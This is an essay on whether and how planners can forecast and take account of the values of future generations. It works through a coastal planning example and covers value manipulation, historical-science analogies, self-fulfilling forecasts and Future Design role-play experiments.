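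A programme to teach people not to mind a ruined coast could fail in similar ways. Suppose it succeeds with probability $s$, and later residents give the ruined coast a 10 if it succeeds and a 2 if it fails. The ruined coast's expected score is $10s + 2(1-s) = 2 + 8s$, which exceeds the wild coast's 9 only if $s > 0.875$. A cautious official who used the future-values definition would probably keep the coast wild. But her decision would depend on the programme's chance of failure, and she would have to change it if better teachers made success likely enough.

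### Which value changes are acceptable?

Like Danaher, van de Poel separates explaining a value change from judging it, so someone can accept his whole account of the pill and still welcome the new morality, deplore it or think it morally neutral. People may also be unable to judge a change because a new technology has put them in situations that nobody has enough experience with. He does not judge the sexual revolution himself, though he thinks it changed people's views about what is acceptable but probably not what is in fact acceptable.

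He suggests that we might understand values as beliefs about what is good. A change in values is then justified when the change in belief is justified, for example by new information or experience. Residents who come to value an ugly salt marsh because they learn that young fish shelter there have a reason for the change, while those who come to like a ruined harbour because their schoolbooks praised it every year have no comparable reason. But the girl beside the ruins has more experience of living there than any official in the capital, and every day may confirm that life there is pleasant. Her belief could be justified by all the evidence she has, even though the government has kept the rest from her.

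This suggests amending the future-values definition to count only values formed without manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving her reasons. The planner would then set aside the rating of 10 and ask how residents would rate the neglected coast if nobody had manipulated them. If the answer were 3, the wild coast would score higher at every value of $w$.

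Finding that answer is harder than it looks, because there is no untaught population to ask. The children of the wild coast also learned their values from somebody, perhaps on school trips to see the seals. If the planner sets aside everything that people learned from others, she loses the wild coast's 9 too. She has to separate manipulation from education, and the obvious ways of doing so all let something through:

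- **Lies.** A schoolbook that calls toxic sand safe is manipulative. But a government could also teach contentment using only true statements, by describing the charm of ruins and never mentioning harbours.
- **Motives.** The government wants to save money, which counts against its programme. But a town might also teach children to love the dunes because it hopes for tourists, and the children could still have good reason to love them.
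- **Later endorsement.** A value might be acceptable if people would keep it after learning how they came by it. This test respects their judgement, but a thorough programme would also teach them to be grateful for it.

Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others support it. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for example, found little support for female genital cutting although it was widespread. Some residents may likewise praise the ruins only because they think their neighbours do. Confidential interviews could reveal this, but they could not expose the programme's influence on residents whose praise has become sincere.

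The planner could instead try to filter out bad influences by specifying ideal conditions, as in David Lewis's theory of value. Van de Poel objects that choosing those conditions is itself a value judgement, which no appeal to desires can replace. He also reports a result from the philosopher Graham Oddie. If the members of a group care about each other and keep revising their desires to take account of what the others want, they can all end up wanting the same thing, which might seem a good candidate for a shared value. But if one member cares only for himself, everyone else may end up wanting what he wants. So a selfish developer with kind neighbours could win unanimous support for his hotel without lying to anyone.

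Deciding what counts as manipulation therefore requires someone's standard. If it is today's standard, the decision again depends on present values, since officials will tend to see lessons they approve of as education and the rest as manipulation. If it is later people's standard, the government can shape that too. A moral realist might appeal to a standard that holds regardless of what anyone thinks, but anyone confident enough to judge schoolbooks by it could perhaps use it to judge coastal policy directly.

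The three standards will give the same result in the crudest cases, such as lies about toxic sand, and a rule that covered only those cases would still be worth having. But it would not help where people get used to the decay without being taught to. If they rate their coast 10, it still counts as desirable under the amended definition.

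## What can be known about values nobody holds yet

A planner cannot apply even an amended future-values definition without knowing something about later values. People usually find out what others value by asking them, or by watching what they pay for, protect and complain about. Neither is possible with people who have not been born. Researchers also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A weather forecaster can check each forecast within days, and after a few hundred she knows how far to trust her method. Someone who forecasts the values of 2150 gets one check, probably after her death, and it covers only the future that came about. If the town builds on the coast, nobody will ever learn what people raised beside a wild coast would have valued.

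Virmajoki writes that futures studies has "no metaphysical telescopes", meaning that it cannot observe the future directly. But he is more hopeful about studying the future in general than about asking what future generations value. In *The shining*, he points out that historians, astrophysicists and evolutionary biologists also study things they cannot observe directly, by gathering indirect evidence. Perhaps researchers could study future generations' values in the same way.

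### Traces of the past

Moa were flightless birds of New Zealand that stood up to three metres tall. No living person has seen one, yet the philosopher Adrian Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, says we know what killed them. Polynesian settlers arrived around the twelfth century, burned forests, hunted the birds and brought rats with them, and within a few centuries the moa were gone. Researchers know this from what Currie calls traces, the remains of past events, which here include moa bones and the settlers' baskets, crops and rats. Sometimes a single trace is enough to learn something about the past. In his book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Currie (2018) gives the example of an extinct species of platypus that palaeontologists described from one fossil tooth.

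The people of 2150 have left no traces from which we could infer their values. We can observe some of the causes of those values, such as today's schools, rents and sea level, but causes are much weaker evidence than traces. A moa bone can only have come from a moa, whereas the same school might produce people who love wild places or people who are sick of hearing about them.

The comparison with historical science helps only because historical scientists do not rely on traces alone. Currie argues that they also use other evidence, above all in "unlucky" situations where few remains survive or time has badly damaged them. They check whether past events fit together, as the settlers' arrival fits the disappearance of the moa. They use analogies, so badgers can help to explain kiwis because both dig burrows, hunt grubs at night and rely on smell, even though the two are not close relatives.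 They also run simulations. Someone studying later values can do all three, by asking whether a value fits the rest of a scenario, looking for a society that has already lived in similar conditions, or modelling how a norm spreads.

A researcher who uses an analogy to predict values in 2150 cannot check the result against physical traces. A biologist who suspects from an analogy that hunters killed the moa can look for the remains of their meals. Currie thinks a speculative hypothesis can be valuable even if it is probably false, because it may lead researchers to new evidence, but a hypothesis about 2150 does this less often. Even a well-supported conclusion about the moa may not hold for other animals. Currie doubts that humans wiped out large animals everywhere. In North America, for example, wolves and other animals arrived with the people, so it is hard to tell which newcomers caused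 the extinctions. A researcher who knows why one fishing village stopped caring about its harbour should be just as careful about applying that explanation to another village.

Psychologists can put living people in an unfamiliar situation and see whether what they value changes. This gives them one advantage over palaeontologists, who cannot experiment on extinct animals such as the moa. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* describes the historical sciences as unable to produce new data by experiment.

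### Mapping the possibilities

Danaher wants to map the values people could hold, rather than predict which ones they will hold, and then work out what might move a society from one set of values to another. A set of values includes a list of goods, a moral circle, a ranking and an attitude towards the goods. For example, one person may want as much freedom in the world as possible, while another may think only that each person's freedom must be respected.

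A researcher draws the map by reading philosophers' theories of a value, finding the dimensions on which they differ, and listing every combination of positions on those dimensions. Danaher's example is political freedom, which Christian List and Laura Valentini mapped in 2016. Theories of freedom are about interference, but they disagree about whether the mere power to interfere counts and whether justified interference counts.

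Suppose a landowner could close the path to the beach whenever he liked, without good reason, but never does. Suppose also that the town rightly closes the beach for six weeks every spring so that seabirds can nest. The table shows which of these facts makes walkers less free.

| | Only unjustified interference counts | All interference counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Only actual interference counts** | Neither | The town's closure |
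| **Possible interference counts too** | The landowner's power | Both |

So four populations could all prize freedom and disagree completely about the same beach. A researcher who asked people every ten years how important freedom was to them might get the same answer for a century and miss the population's move from one corner of the table to another.

The map soon becomes unmanageable. Danaher names ten goods that might appear on anybody's list, from pleasure and friendship to money and food. These can be ranked in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways without ties, and that number doesn't include differences over who counts morally. He thinks people can picture two or three dimensions and will need computers for more. Some combinations will be impossible. For example, a society may be unable to maximise both freedom and equality. Psychology may exclude others. According to one theory he cites, human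 morality has only five or six basic dimensions, which might limit how far any society's values can vary.

### Looking for causes

The second step is to find out why values change. Danaher suggests three sources of evidence.

The first source of evidence is history. The historian Ian Morris argued that a society's values depend on how it obtains its energy. Foragers have a precarious food supply, so they share when they can and tend to be fairly equal. Farmers without machines need a lot of labour, often slave labour, and come to regard inequality as right. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour political equality and equality between the sexes, but are more tolerant of differences in wealth. Ideas can also change values. Kwame Anthony Appiah traced several moral revolutions to new conceptions of honour. Danaher expects ideas and material conditions to influence each other.

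Other cultures provide natural experiments. The philosopher Owen Flanagan found that Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the value of the individual self and of righteous anger, both of which Western liberals embrace. Each group therefore shows the other that its values are optional. Some societies have also faced certain conditions earlier than others. For example, a planner who wonders how people will feel about a ruined harbour could visit a town whose harbour fell into the sea forty years ago.

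Experiments are a final source of evidence. In the Moral Machine, researchers at MIT gave millions of people dilemmas about whom a driverless car should sacrifice, and found that answers differed between cultures. Danaher admits that even this study covered only one technology and one kind of dilemma, and that such results should be applied to whole societies with caution.

All three sources provide evidence about how values change, but each is hard to use. Nobody can rerun the industrial revolution without coal to see whether slavery would still have ended. The town with the ruined harbour may also be poorer or more religious than ours, and those differences could explain its values. TSElosophers (2022), a reading group in Turku that included Virmajoki, supported Danaher's project but doubted that he had described his methods in enough detail for such a daunting task. The group also worried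 that the term "moral paradigm" suggests that everybody starts at the same point on the map and moves together. On the coast, the young might change their values while the old keep theirs, and a single dot for the whole town would then represent neither group.

*Predicting what future people value*, an online introduction, is more confident and claims that researchers have already made significant progress. When a reader asked what they had achieved, the writer cited essays by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom on how competition might eliminate compassionate values, but conceded that these were not "successful predictions". The same is true of the field as a whole. Researchers have identified considerations that matter, but nobody has yet been able to test how well they predict future values when combined.

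### Which possibilities are realistic?

Danaher says that some possible values are not worth exploring. People could conceivably come to value only the pleasure of scratching their knees, but planners need not worry about that. In *Future of Values. Some reflections*, Virmajoki therefore distinguishes values that are logically possible from those people could adopt in practice, given the limits of human life. He thinks considering the first kind stretches the imagination and considering the second helps researchers decide which values to investigate.

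Jeroen Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, offers a more exact way to narrow the map. A change in values is a realistic possibility if it meets two conditions:

1. Nothing we know rules it out.
2. Something we know supports it, such as a plausible mechanism that would bring it about, or a precedent in history.

The world of knee-scratchers meets the first condition but fails the second. Suppose instead that somebody suggests that by 2150 people will think it wrong to walk on the beach. We know of nothing that rules this out. There is a plausible mechanism, because a rising sea would narrow the beaches until walkers and nesting birds competed for the same strip of sand. There is also a loose precedent, since many people in Western societies have come to see carbon emissions as a moral matter rather than a purely technical one. The suggestion is therefore realistic, though not necessarily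 likely.

Things can also lose their moral importance. English society severely condemned illegitimate birth until the early twentieth century, but Hopster observes that hardly anyone there now attaches moral significance to it. Similarly, the grandchildren of residents who are now furious about second homes may not see why they mattered. Hopster therefore objects to Danaher's tendency to start from a fixed list of goods. Sustainability is a recent value, and Hopster does not think it reduces to anything on that list. He suggests asking which problems a society will face, because new values are often responses to problems.

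Hopster's conditions rule out idle speculation but still admit a lot. Almost everything, including human sacrifice, has been approved of by some society, so a researcher who accepts any precedent will exclude very little. She has to ask whether the circumstances behind the precedent could return, and judge how much support is enough. The conditions also exclude some changes that will happen. Somebody who applied them in 1850 could hardly have foreseen the right to be forgotten online. Hopster allows for this by distinguishing real possibilities, which depend on the state of the world, from realistic ones, which depend on what we know about it. Researchers can list only the realistic possibilities, which may not match the real ones.

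Even the realistic changes may be too many to study. Hopster suggests approaching them as he would climate risks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change once called a collapse of the Atlantic current system this century highly unlikely, but he thinks planners should consider it anyway because it is realistic and would do enormous harm. For values, he would have them first ask which changes would be most damaging, then check whether those are realistic. A town that relies on a sea wall might ask what would happen if later residents no longer cared enough to maintain it. If such a change is realistic, the engineers could choose a wall that deteriorates slowly and gives people time to leave.

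This advice is sensible for building walls but less suitable for finding out what later people will value, because a researcher who looks only for dangerous changes will produce a gloomy selection. She will also judge which changes are dangerous by present values. If she lists "people stop caring about the dunes" as a risk, she has already sided with present values over future ones.

### Old principles in new circumstances

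Virmajoki instead starts with the values people hold now and asks how they would have to change if circumstances changed. In the same blog post, he extends reflective equilibrium to this purpose. Researchers can remove or replace a principle to see what else would change, and ask how far each principle depends on the conditions in which people live.

His example is the value of simple explanations in science. He supposes that we prize them partly because our minds are limited and we want to cope effectively with the world. If computers became much more powerful, and the main problems of the age, such as climate problems, were extremely complex, a complicated model that predicts accurately would help people cope better than a simple one. People might then stop preferring simplicity, even though they would want to cope as much as we do.

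The same reasoning applies on the coast. Residents find the salt marsh ugly and would rather have a sandy beach. If they like the beach because it is a safe place for their children to play, and storms grow worse, they may come to value the marsh because it weakens the waves. The planner therefore has a reason to expect a value that hardly anyone holds yet.

The inference depends on correctly identifying what stays the same. In Virmajoki's example, the wish to cope is constant and the taste for simplicity is only a means to it. But some scientists may love simple explanations because they want to understand the world, and they would not be satisfied by a computer that predicts the weather without anybody knowing how. And people keep preferences long after the original reason has gone. The method also does not help predict changes in the underlying wish, such as people caring less about their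 children's safety or wanting to keep seals safe too. It can show that later people would have reason to value the marsh if they still have the same wish and live in a certain way, but not whether they will value it.

### Values and circumstances in one package

Virmajoki argues that a planner cannot first forecast future circumstances, such as the sea level, the population and the price of land, and then work out what people living in them would value, because the circumstances also depend on the values. He writes that "future values and their context come in the same package". For example, the price of land in 2100 will depend on how much people want to live by the sea, which will depend in turn on what living there is like.

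His remedy is to keep only scenarios in which the two fit, which is why he rejected the society that adores science but does not fund it. Historical scientists similarly test whether past events fit together, but they have traces that fix some of those events. Researchers can date both the settlers' arrival and the death of the last moa, and the story would be wrong if the settlers had arrived later. In a scenario about 2150, the writer can change either side. If she notices that her residents love a harbour they do not repair, she can make them poorer or make them love it less, and either change makes the story consistent.

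The writer should also be careful about discarding misfits between what people value and how they live, which are common in real societies. Loder complained that people who sincerely want to protect the future still let short-term costs take priority. A misfit can last for decades and may cause the next change, as it did with the right to be forgotten. A rule that removed every misfit would leave only stable societies, so it would be better to require the writer to explain each one. If rich residents love a harbour but let it decay, she should be able to say what stops them from repairing it, perhaps a lawsuit over who owns the wall.

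### Imagining values we do not share

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the values first. People have difficulty imagining worlds with other rules, which philosophers and psychologists call imaginative resistance. The difficulty seems to be worst when the rules are moral. Readers who accept a dragon in a story may balk if the story requires them to endorse cruelty. If we cannot imagine values very different from ours, these methods will produce only variations on our own.

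Danaher replies that researchers dispute the nature of this resistance, and that the moral variety of history and art shows that people can overcome it. He also distinguishes being moved by a value from describing it. Historians of science can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, without believing in it. A futures researcher could similarly describe future values without holding them. That seems enough for a planner, who needs to know how later residents would rank the coasts but does not have to agree with them.

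A historian can read books by chemists who believed in phlogiston, and an anthropologist's hosts can correct her, but nobody from 2150 can object to a description that gets them wrong. Danaher also suggests taking present values to their logical extremes, for instance by imagining that we cared about all sentient life equally. This is a good exercise, and it produces values that some people may well come to hold, but it starts from the values we have now. We would not find a value this way unless it derived from ours, and we cannot tell how many other values there are.

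### Forecasts that change what they are about

Forecasts of human behaviour can change that behaviour because people read them, whereas a volcano is unaffected by what geologists publish. Karl Popper made this part of his case against predictive social science in 1957. Danaher, who reports the argument, largely accepts it and agrees that researchers may rule out some futures but will never narrow them down to one. His example is the prediction that technology is leading to a society without privacy. People who like that prospect can cite the prediction when they campaign to relax privacy law, and people who hate it can organise to stop it.

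A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far this matters. Let $p$ be the share of later residents who will love wild places according to a published forecast, and suppose that people are somewhat inclined to go along with what they expect others to value, so that the share who actually come to love them is

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

A forecast of 30 per cent would then produce 38 per cent and so be wrong, while a forecast of 50 per cent would produce 50 per cent. The forecaster can therefore be right if she knows how people will react and allows for it.

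The problem is worse if people follow the crowd more closely, because more than one forecast can then make itself true. Suppose that 80 per cent of people will love wild places if the published forecast is above one half, and only 20 per cent will if it is below. A forecaster could publish either 80 or 20 per cent and be right, so her success would not show that she had discovered anything. A government that wanted to neglect the coast could publish the lower figure and later claim to have foreseen the public's values, when its own report had caused them.

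Danaher answers that every study of the future has this problem and that it is no reason to stop. He also hopes that considering a wider range of possible values will make people slower to welcome or dread any one of them. Publishing several scenarios probably influences people less than publishing a single forecast, though readers may still assume that those scenarios are the only possible ones.

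### What a planner can do with a range

Someone who knew how values could change would still have to decide how to respond. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022) distinguishes eight ways to respond to the prospect of radical moral change, and does not defend any of them as correct. Which response seems reasonable depends partly on how certain the change is and partly on prior views about ethics. Even if they predict the same change, a person who expects later people to be wiser might try to adopt their values early, while one who expects them to be corrupt might try to prevent the change.

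A planner who has already chosen the future-values definition can set this objection aside, since she has decided what to aim for and only wants to know what later residents will think. Her difficulty is that the methods give her a range of values each coast's residents might hold, not the values they will actually hold. Suppose the wild coast's residents would rate it between 5 and 9 out of 10 across the realistic possibilities, and the built-up coast's residents would rate theirs between 4 and 9. The ranges overlap almost completely, so she cannot rank the two plans without knowing which values are more likely.

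She can reject a plan if its highest possible score is below another plan's lowest. Suppose the town proposed to bury toxic waste in the dunes, and informed residents would rate the result between 0 and 3 on any realistic set of values. That plan would score below both of the others. This judgment is only as reliable as her list of possibilities, but she does not need to know which of them will come true. She cannot rule out the neglected coast this way, because its score still ranges from 2 to 10 depending on whether the teaching works.

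## Asking living people to answer for future generations

The planner could narrow her range of possible scores if she knew which values later residents will hold. She cannot ask them, but she might ask a stand-in, a living person who answers in their place. Futures researchers have tried this since the 1960s, and some governments now appoint officials for a similar purpose. A stand-in's answers may reveal her own values, how much she cares about later people, or what those people will value. Only the last would help a planner who has adopted the future-values definition.

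### A game and a questionnaire from the 1960s

In 1965 and 1966 the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher directed a project at the University of Pittsburgh on how technology would change American values by 2000. The Carnegie Corporation and IBM paid for it, and Baier and Rescher published the results in 1969 as *Values and the Future*.

Olaf Helmer, listed as Helmer-Hirschberg in the catalogue of his employer, the research organisation RAND, designed a workshop for the project's conference in September 1966. *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1966) described it as a simulation of social planning that would lead to a moral evaluation of alternative futures. *Values and the Future*, a review of the book in *Reason* magazine, explains how the workshop worked.

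The organisers listed twenty developments that might arrive by 2000, among them weather control, household robots, ocean farming, a hundred-year life span and drugs that control personality. Two groups of planners divided resources among these developments, and a development would arrive sooner if it received more resources. The organisers told one group to maximise gross national product and the other to maximise human freedom. Players who played teenagers, the poor, the aged, housewives, middle-class employees and the cultural elite then judged the results as if they were living in 2000.

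The two groups produced surprisingly similar plans. Reason's reviewer attributed this to the participants' shared outlook, since they came from places such as IBM, RAND, the National Science Foundation and Harvard. Wealth and freedom may also call for many of the same inventions. But if the reviewer was right, the result is a bad sign for role-playing, because the planners' own values influenced the plans even though the organisers had told them exactly what to value. Someone playing a resident of 2150 has less guidance, since she has to work out for herself what that resident values.

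The players who spoke for teenagers, the poor and the aged preferred the freer world more often than the other players did. The reviewer thought this easy to predict, which suggests that the players relied on what people in 1966 already believed about the young and the poor. A player who spoke for a poor teenager in 2000 had to imagine a different position in society as well as the effects of 34 years. Helmer could have tested how well the players imagined that position by inviting some poor teenagers at the time and comparing their answers with the players'.

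Rescher used a questionnaire, which the book prints in full, to find out how American values might change by 2000. From the answers he listed values that would come under severe strain and change as a result, including humanitarianism, patriotism, the domestic virtues, self-reliance and faith in progress. The reviewer for Reason warned libertarian readers that social accountability might become more important, and individualism, property rights and personal liberty less important. The reviewer expected the technique to become more reliable with time, and did not say how many people had answered.

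In *The Future as an Object of Research*, Rescher explains why he wanted to question experts. Forecasters can also extend past trends or build a mathematical model, but trends mislead when there is a sharp break with the past, and nobody had a model of social change. An expert may notice what Rescher calls a nascent cause, whose effects are only beginning to appear and which is still hidden by more prominent factors, and can take it into account even without being able to fully state the evidence. Rescher did not claim that questioning experts solved the problem. He wrote that the tools for predicting value change were "sadly lacking", and that we know fashions will change, and largely why, but mostly don't know what the next fashion will be.

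The questionnaire has one advantage over the game: it produces predictions about later people's values, such as that Americans will care less about property rights, and these can turn out to be false. Although 2000 has passed, the predictions are hard to score. "Might lose importance" gives no amount, and a libertarian and a socialist could disagree about whether property rights had lost importance by then. A fair score would also need a record of how much Americans prized each value in the 1960s. Baier and Rescher admitted in their preface that researchers lacked even a terminology for recording a group's values, let alone precise instruments.

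Rescher did suggest what such an instrument might measure. A person who holds a value is prepared to spend time, money or effort on it, or to put up with discomfort for it, so a change in how much she spends or puts up with would indicate a change in how strongly she holds the value. If someone had measured how much time Americans gave to public service in 1966 and again in 2000, the prediction about that value would have been easy to check. According to Reason, however, his essay offered no technique for measuring such changes. Until somebody checks the list of predictions against what happened, it is evidence only of what the respondents expected and perhaps of what worried them.

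The project's directors hoped to guide social change in directions "at least not incompatible with the realization of our deepest values", rather than defer to the people of 2000. In *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, Rescher (1967) also discussed how to pass socially beneficial values on to the young when the institutions that used to teach those values were in decline. He thought this was where knowledge was most lacking. Officials who learned how to do it could change the values they had forecast.

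### Playing the next generation for money

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed Future Design. In its best-known form, some people taking part in a decision speak as an imaginary future generation and negotiate with the rest. Saijo believes people have a capacity, which he calls futurability, to give something up for the sake of later people and be happier for it. He thinks present institutions seldom bring out this capacity, but that role-playing can.

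Researchers test this with a game called the intergenerational sustainability dilemma. In the version used in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), players form a queue, with each representing a generation. A player can take a payoff of $X$ or a smaller one of $X - D$. If she takes $X$, both options permanently fall by $D$ for every player after her. In an invented example where $X$ is 40 and $D$ is 10, the first five players get 40, 30, 20, 10 and nothing if everyone takes the larger payoff. If everyone takes the smaller one, each gets 30. Only the first player, who chooses before anyone else, does better when everyone takes the larger payoff.

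Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, had earlier tried a version in which each generation was a group of three. The members had ten minutes to agree on the selfish or the sustainable option, and their earnings depended on the choice. In some groups, one member represented future generations. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of these groups chose the sustainable option, against 28 per cent of the others.

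Kuo and colleagues also describe a later analysis of what people say in these discussions. Groups with a representative talked more, and gave more reasons for and against considering later generations. People held back partly because they feared that a later group would take the money anyway and their sacrifice would be wasted. Residents of a town that spends ten years restoring its dunes have the same worry about their successors.

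A representative might succeed only because two people find it awkward to argue with a third who has a noble role. Shahen and colleagues ruled out that explanation by having people decide alone. Each participant first imagined being in the next generation and said what they wanted from the one before it, then returned to their own generation and chose. They did this in 36 situations, only one of which was real and affected anyone's payoff. The situations differed in how selfish earlier players had been and in how many later players could still earn something if the selfishness continued. According to Kuo and colleagues, participants who first imagined themselves in the next generation were 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option.

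These results are good evidence that role-playing can increase people's concern for later generations, at least during the game. But they don't show what those generations will value, because the organisers decided in advance that every generation in the game wants money.

The earlier formula for ranking the coasts, $wp + (1-w)q$, makes the difference clearer. A stand-in does not know $q$, a plan's score by later values, and can only guess it. If her guess is $\hat{q}$, her own rating of the plan is

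$$wp + (1-w)\hat{q}.$$

In this formula, $p$ is what she values, $1-w$ is her concern for later people, and $\hat{q}$ is what she thinks they will value. The players in the laboratory all know what a later player wants, so a change in their choices must come mainly from $w$.

Outside the laboratory, the guess can change too. Suppose a resident who needs a house gives the built-up coast 8 and the wild coast 5, and guesses that later residents would give them 6 and 9. If $w$ is 0.7, she prefers building by 7.4 to 6.2. A role-playing exercise might lower $w$ to 0.4, and the wild coast would win by 7.4 to 6.8. Or it might leave $w$ alone and change her guesses to 2 and 10, and the wild coast would win by 6.5 to 6.2. Someone who sees only her vote cannot tell which of these happened. Neither result depends on $q$, the score that later residents would actually give.

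### A town and a tax

The first well-known trial with a real community took place in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a first attempt to reconcile generations through this kind of public deliberation. Some participants spoke for the present and others for an imaginary future generation. According to *Futures empathy for foresight research and practice* (Lambert, Selin and Chermack), the groups first deliberated separately, then met to agree on priorities and a vision for 2060. More than half of the measures they agreed on came from the imaginary generation.

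Hara and his colleagues concluded that an imaginary generation can shift decisions in favour of future people. The share of agreed measures that came from the imaginary generation is weak support for this on its own, because if two groups bring equally long lists and compromise, about half of the agreed measures will come from each. To isolate the effect of the role, one would need to know how many measures each side proposed and what happens when two ordinary groups of residents negotiate in the same way. The trial does show that residents who spoke for the present accepted many proposals from neighbours who spoke for 2060, though they may have done so because the proposals were good by present values.

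In December 2021, Kuo and colleagues collected 950 valid responses to an online survey in Taiwan, using quotas for gender, age and region. They randomly assigned 469 respondents to imagine travelling in a time machine to Taiwan in 2050 and to write down what they found there, including the scenery, the air, the wildlife and the inhabitants' lives. These respondents then read that they were back in the present as representatives of future generations. The other 481 skipped the exercise and served as the control group.

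Everyone then compared four carbon taxes with each other and with no tax. Each tax would cut emissions by 50 per cent from their 2005 level by 2050 and raise electricity bills by NT$11,000 per person a year. Without a tax, emissions would rise by 41 per cent. The taxes differed in how the government would use the money. The last column shows how much more likely the time travellers were to prefer each tax to no tax, after allowing for age, income and other differences.

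| Use of the revenue | GDP | Income of the poorest fifth | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in VAT, income tax and social security contributions | +4.1% | +4.2% | 12.4 points |
| Lower VAT and NT$80,000 for each person | +4.6% | +7.5% | 11.2 points |
| NT$100,000 for each person | +3.4% | +5.9% | 11.0 points |
| Kept by the treasury | −1.9% | +2.9% | 12.6 points |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points. The first three taxes come with rebates or tax cuts and a larger economy, so a respondent could support them without sacrificing much. The fourth, in the last row, would raise her bills and slightly shrink the economy in exchange for lower emissions, and the exercise raised support for it about as much as it raised support for the others.

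It is harder to say which part of the exercise was responsible. The control group wrote nothing, while the time travellers had just described Taiwan's environment in 2050 and read a reminder that present emissions affect the future climate. Several minutes of thinking about the climate might have raised their support for a carbon tax even without the role of representative. A third group that wrote about 2050 without receiving the role would have separated these effects. Respondents were also about 7 points more likely to choose either of the first two taxes when the table listed the poor's income, instead of the electricity bill, at the bottom, just above the button. Nobody had to pay a tax, and every respondent received the same NT$50 voucher.

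The survey provides even less evidence about the values of people in 2050. Kuo and colleagues required participants who imagined travelling to that year to write something before they could continue, but did not assess individual answers. The prompts also dealt mostly with circumstances, such as clean or dirty air, and not with what the inhabitants would care about. Someone who pictured them choking on smog presumably assumed they would dislike it, which seems safe to assume even without imagining a trip to 2050.

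Other trials have given mixed results. Kuo and colleagues cite a large survey in which role-players were more willing to accept higher water rates, especially if they were pessimistic about the future. They also cite several workshops on waste, energy and town planning with similar findings. But in an experiment on donations to environmental groups, role-playing made no difference, whether the group worked on current air pollution or future climate change. In Bangladesh, an imaginary future generation strongly influenced rural people but had hardly any effect on people in cities.

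The Bangladeshi result is consistent with Saijo's theory, since city life may suppress futurability. But the result would be odd if the method gave access to later people's values. Villagers and city-dwellers in one country face much the same national future, so if both groups had discovered what their common descendants would want, their answers should have moved closer together. The result makes more sense if the exercise draws on attitudes people already have.

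### Where the answers come from

Some researchers openly use imagined futures to draw out participants' own values. In 2019, Lambert and colleagues combined Future Design with ordinary scenario planning in two-day strategy workshops at four American companies, with about 80 participants. After working through scenarios of the external environment, the participants closed their eyes and imagined themselves in 2060. The organisers told them to forget the scenarios and imagine the future from their own point of view, so that their own values would surface. They then asked the participants to imagine that their company was flourishing and to consider what had contributed most to its survival.

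The exercise could be useful for planning a business. An executive may find that she cares more about the company's reputation than about its next product, and may change her strategy accordingly. But the values she finds are her own, and the exercise doesn't prompt her to consider that the people of 2060 might wish the company had closed in 2030.

Future Design researchers reply that the exercise forms what they call a third self. The participant has both her present outlook and an imagined future one, and she decides using values that are consistent across the two. This may well describe how it feels. Someone who has spent an afternoon defending the people of 2060 may find it difficult to go back to ignoring them. But she still imagined the future outlook herself, so the two outlooks may be consistent only because she produced both.

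Kevin Jae, an independent scholar in Toronto, considers the method naive. He mainly criticizes the futurist Allen Tough, who in 1993 invented five people living on four continents several decades later and asked himself what they would say to us. Tough also had students around the world play future people. He wrote up the results as a letter from the future with seven requests, including a sustainable environment and an end to nuclear and biological weapons. Jae objects that Tough assumed later people would want what present people want. He criticizes the use of imaginary future generations for the same reason.

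Jae goes too far when he concludes that nothing we learn will help us understand the minds of the unborn. Few people in any century would want a nuclear war, so Tough was probably right that future people would rather do without nuclear weapons. But the five characters added nothing to that conclusion, which he could have reached by thinking about what keeps people alive. They would have been more useful if one of them had asked for something that surprised Tough, though even then he could not have checked whether real future people would ask for it.

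History provides a few such checks, and Jae quotes one. In 1947 John Gibson, a Liberal member of the Canadian House of Commons, spoke in favour of repealing the law that restricted Chinese immigration. He wanted Canadians to treat the Chinese with tolerance and generosity, but he also warned of a "solemn responsibility" to later generations to keep Canada white. Many of the people he spoke for have since been born. A good number have Chinese grandparents, and most Canadians today would be ashamed of his warning.

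Gibson may have cared very much about later Canadians, but he wrongly assumed that they would care about the same things he did. Future Design seems able to increase a stand-in's concern for future people, but that would not have corrected Gibson's mistake and might have made him more insistent. Jae also cites the political theorist Magaña's warning that people can use the language of representation to pursue perverse goals. Because the families of 2100 could not contradict him, a developer who wants the empty bay could claim to speak for them.

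To learn more about how well stand-ins guess, researchers could ask each participant to rate the three coasts twice, once for herself and once as a resident of 2100. If the two sets of scores are nearly the same for most people, then $\hat{q}$ is little more than a copy of $p$, and the role has added no information. Researchers could also have people speak for an absent living group. For example, retired residents could answer as the town's twenty-year-olds, and the organisers could then compare their answers with what the twenty-year-olds say. People who guess badly in this test are unlikely to guess well about strangers a century away. Guessing well would be weaker evidence, because retired residents have met young people and read about them.

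If the people of Yahaba had written down in detail what they expected residents of 2060 to value, someone could compare the list with a survey in 2060. This would be the most direct check on their guesses, though it would test them only for the future that their decisions helped bring about. Nearly all existing evidence is weaker than this.

### Official stand-ins

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the office of Future Generations Commissioner to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they take account of the long term, and makes recommendations. A public body must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course, but the commissioner cannot overrule it.

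The United Nations has so far relied on declarations. Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor note that its 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* mentions future generations 36 times and calls for a declaration and a special envoy to represent them. Member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. They pledged to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations and to review what they have done at a high-level meeting of the General Assembly in the session that begins in 2028.

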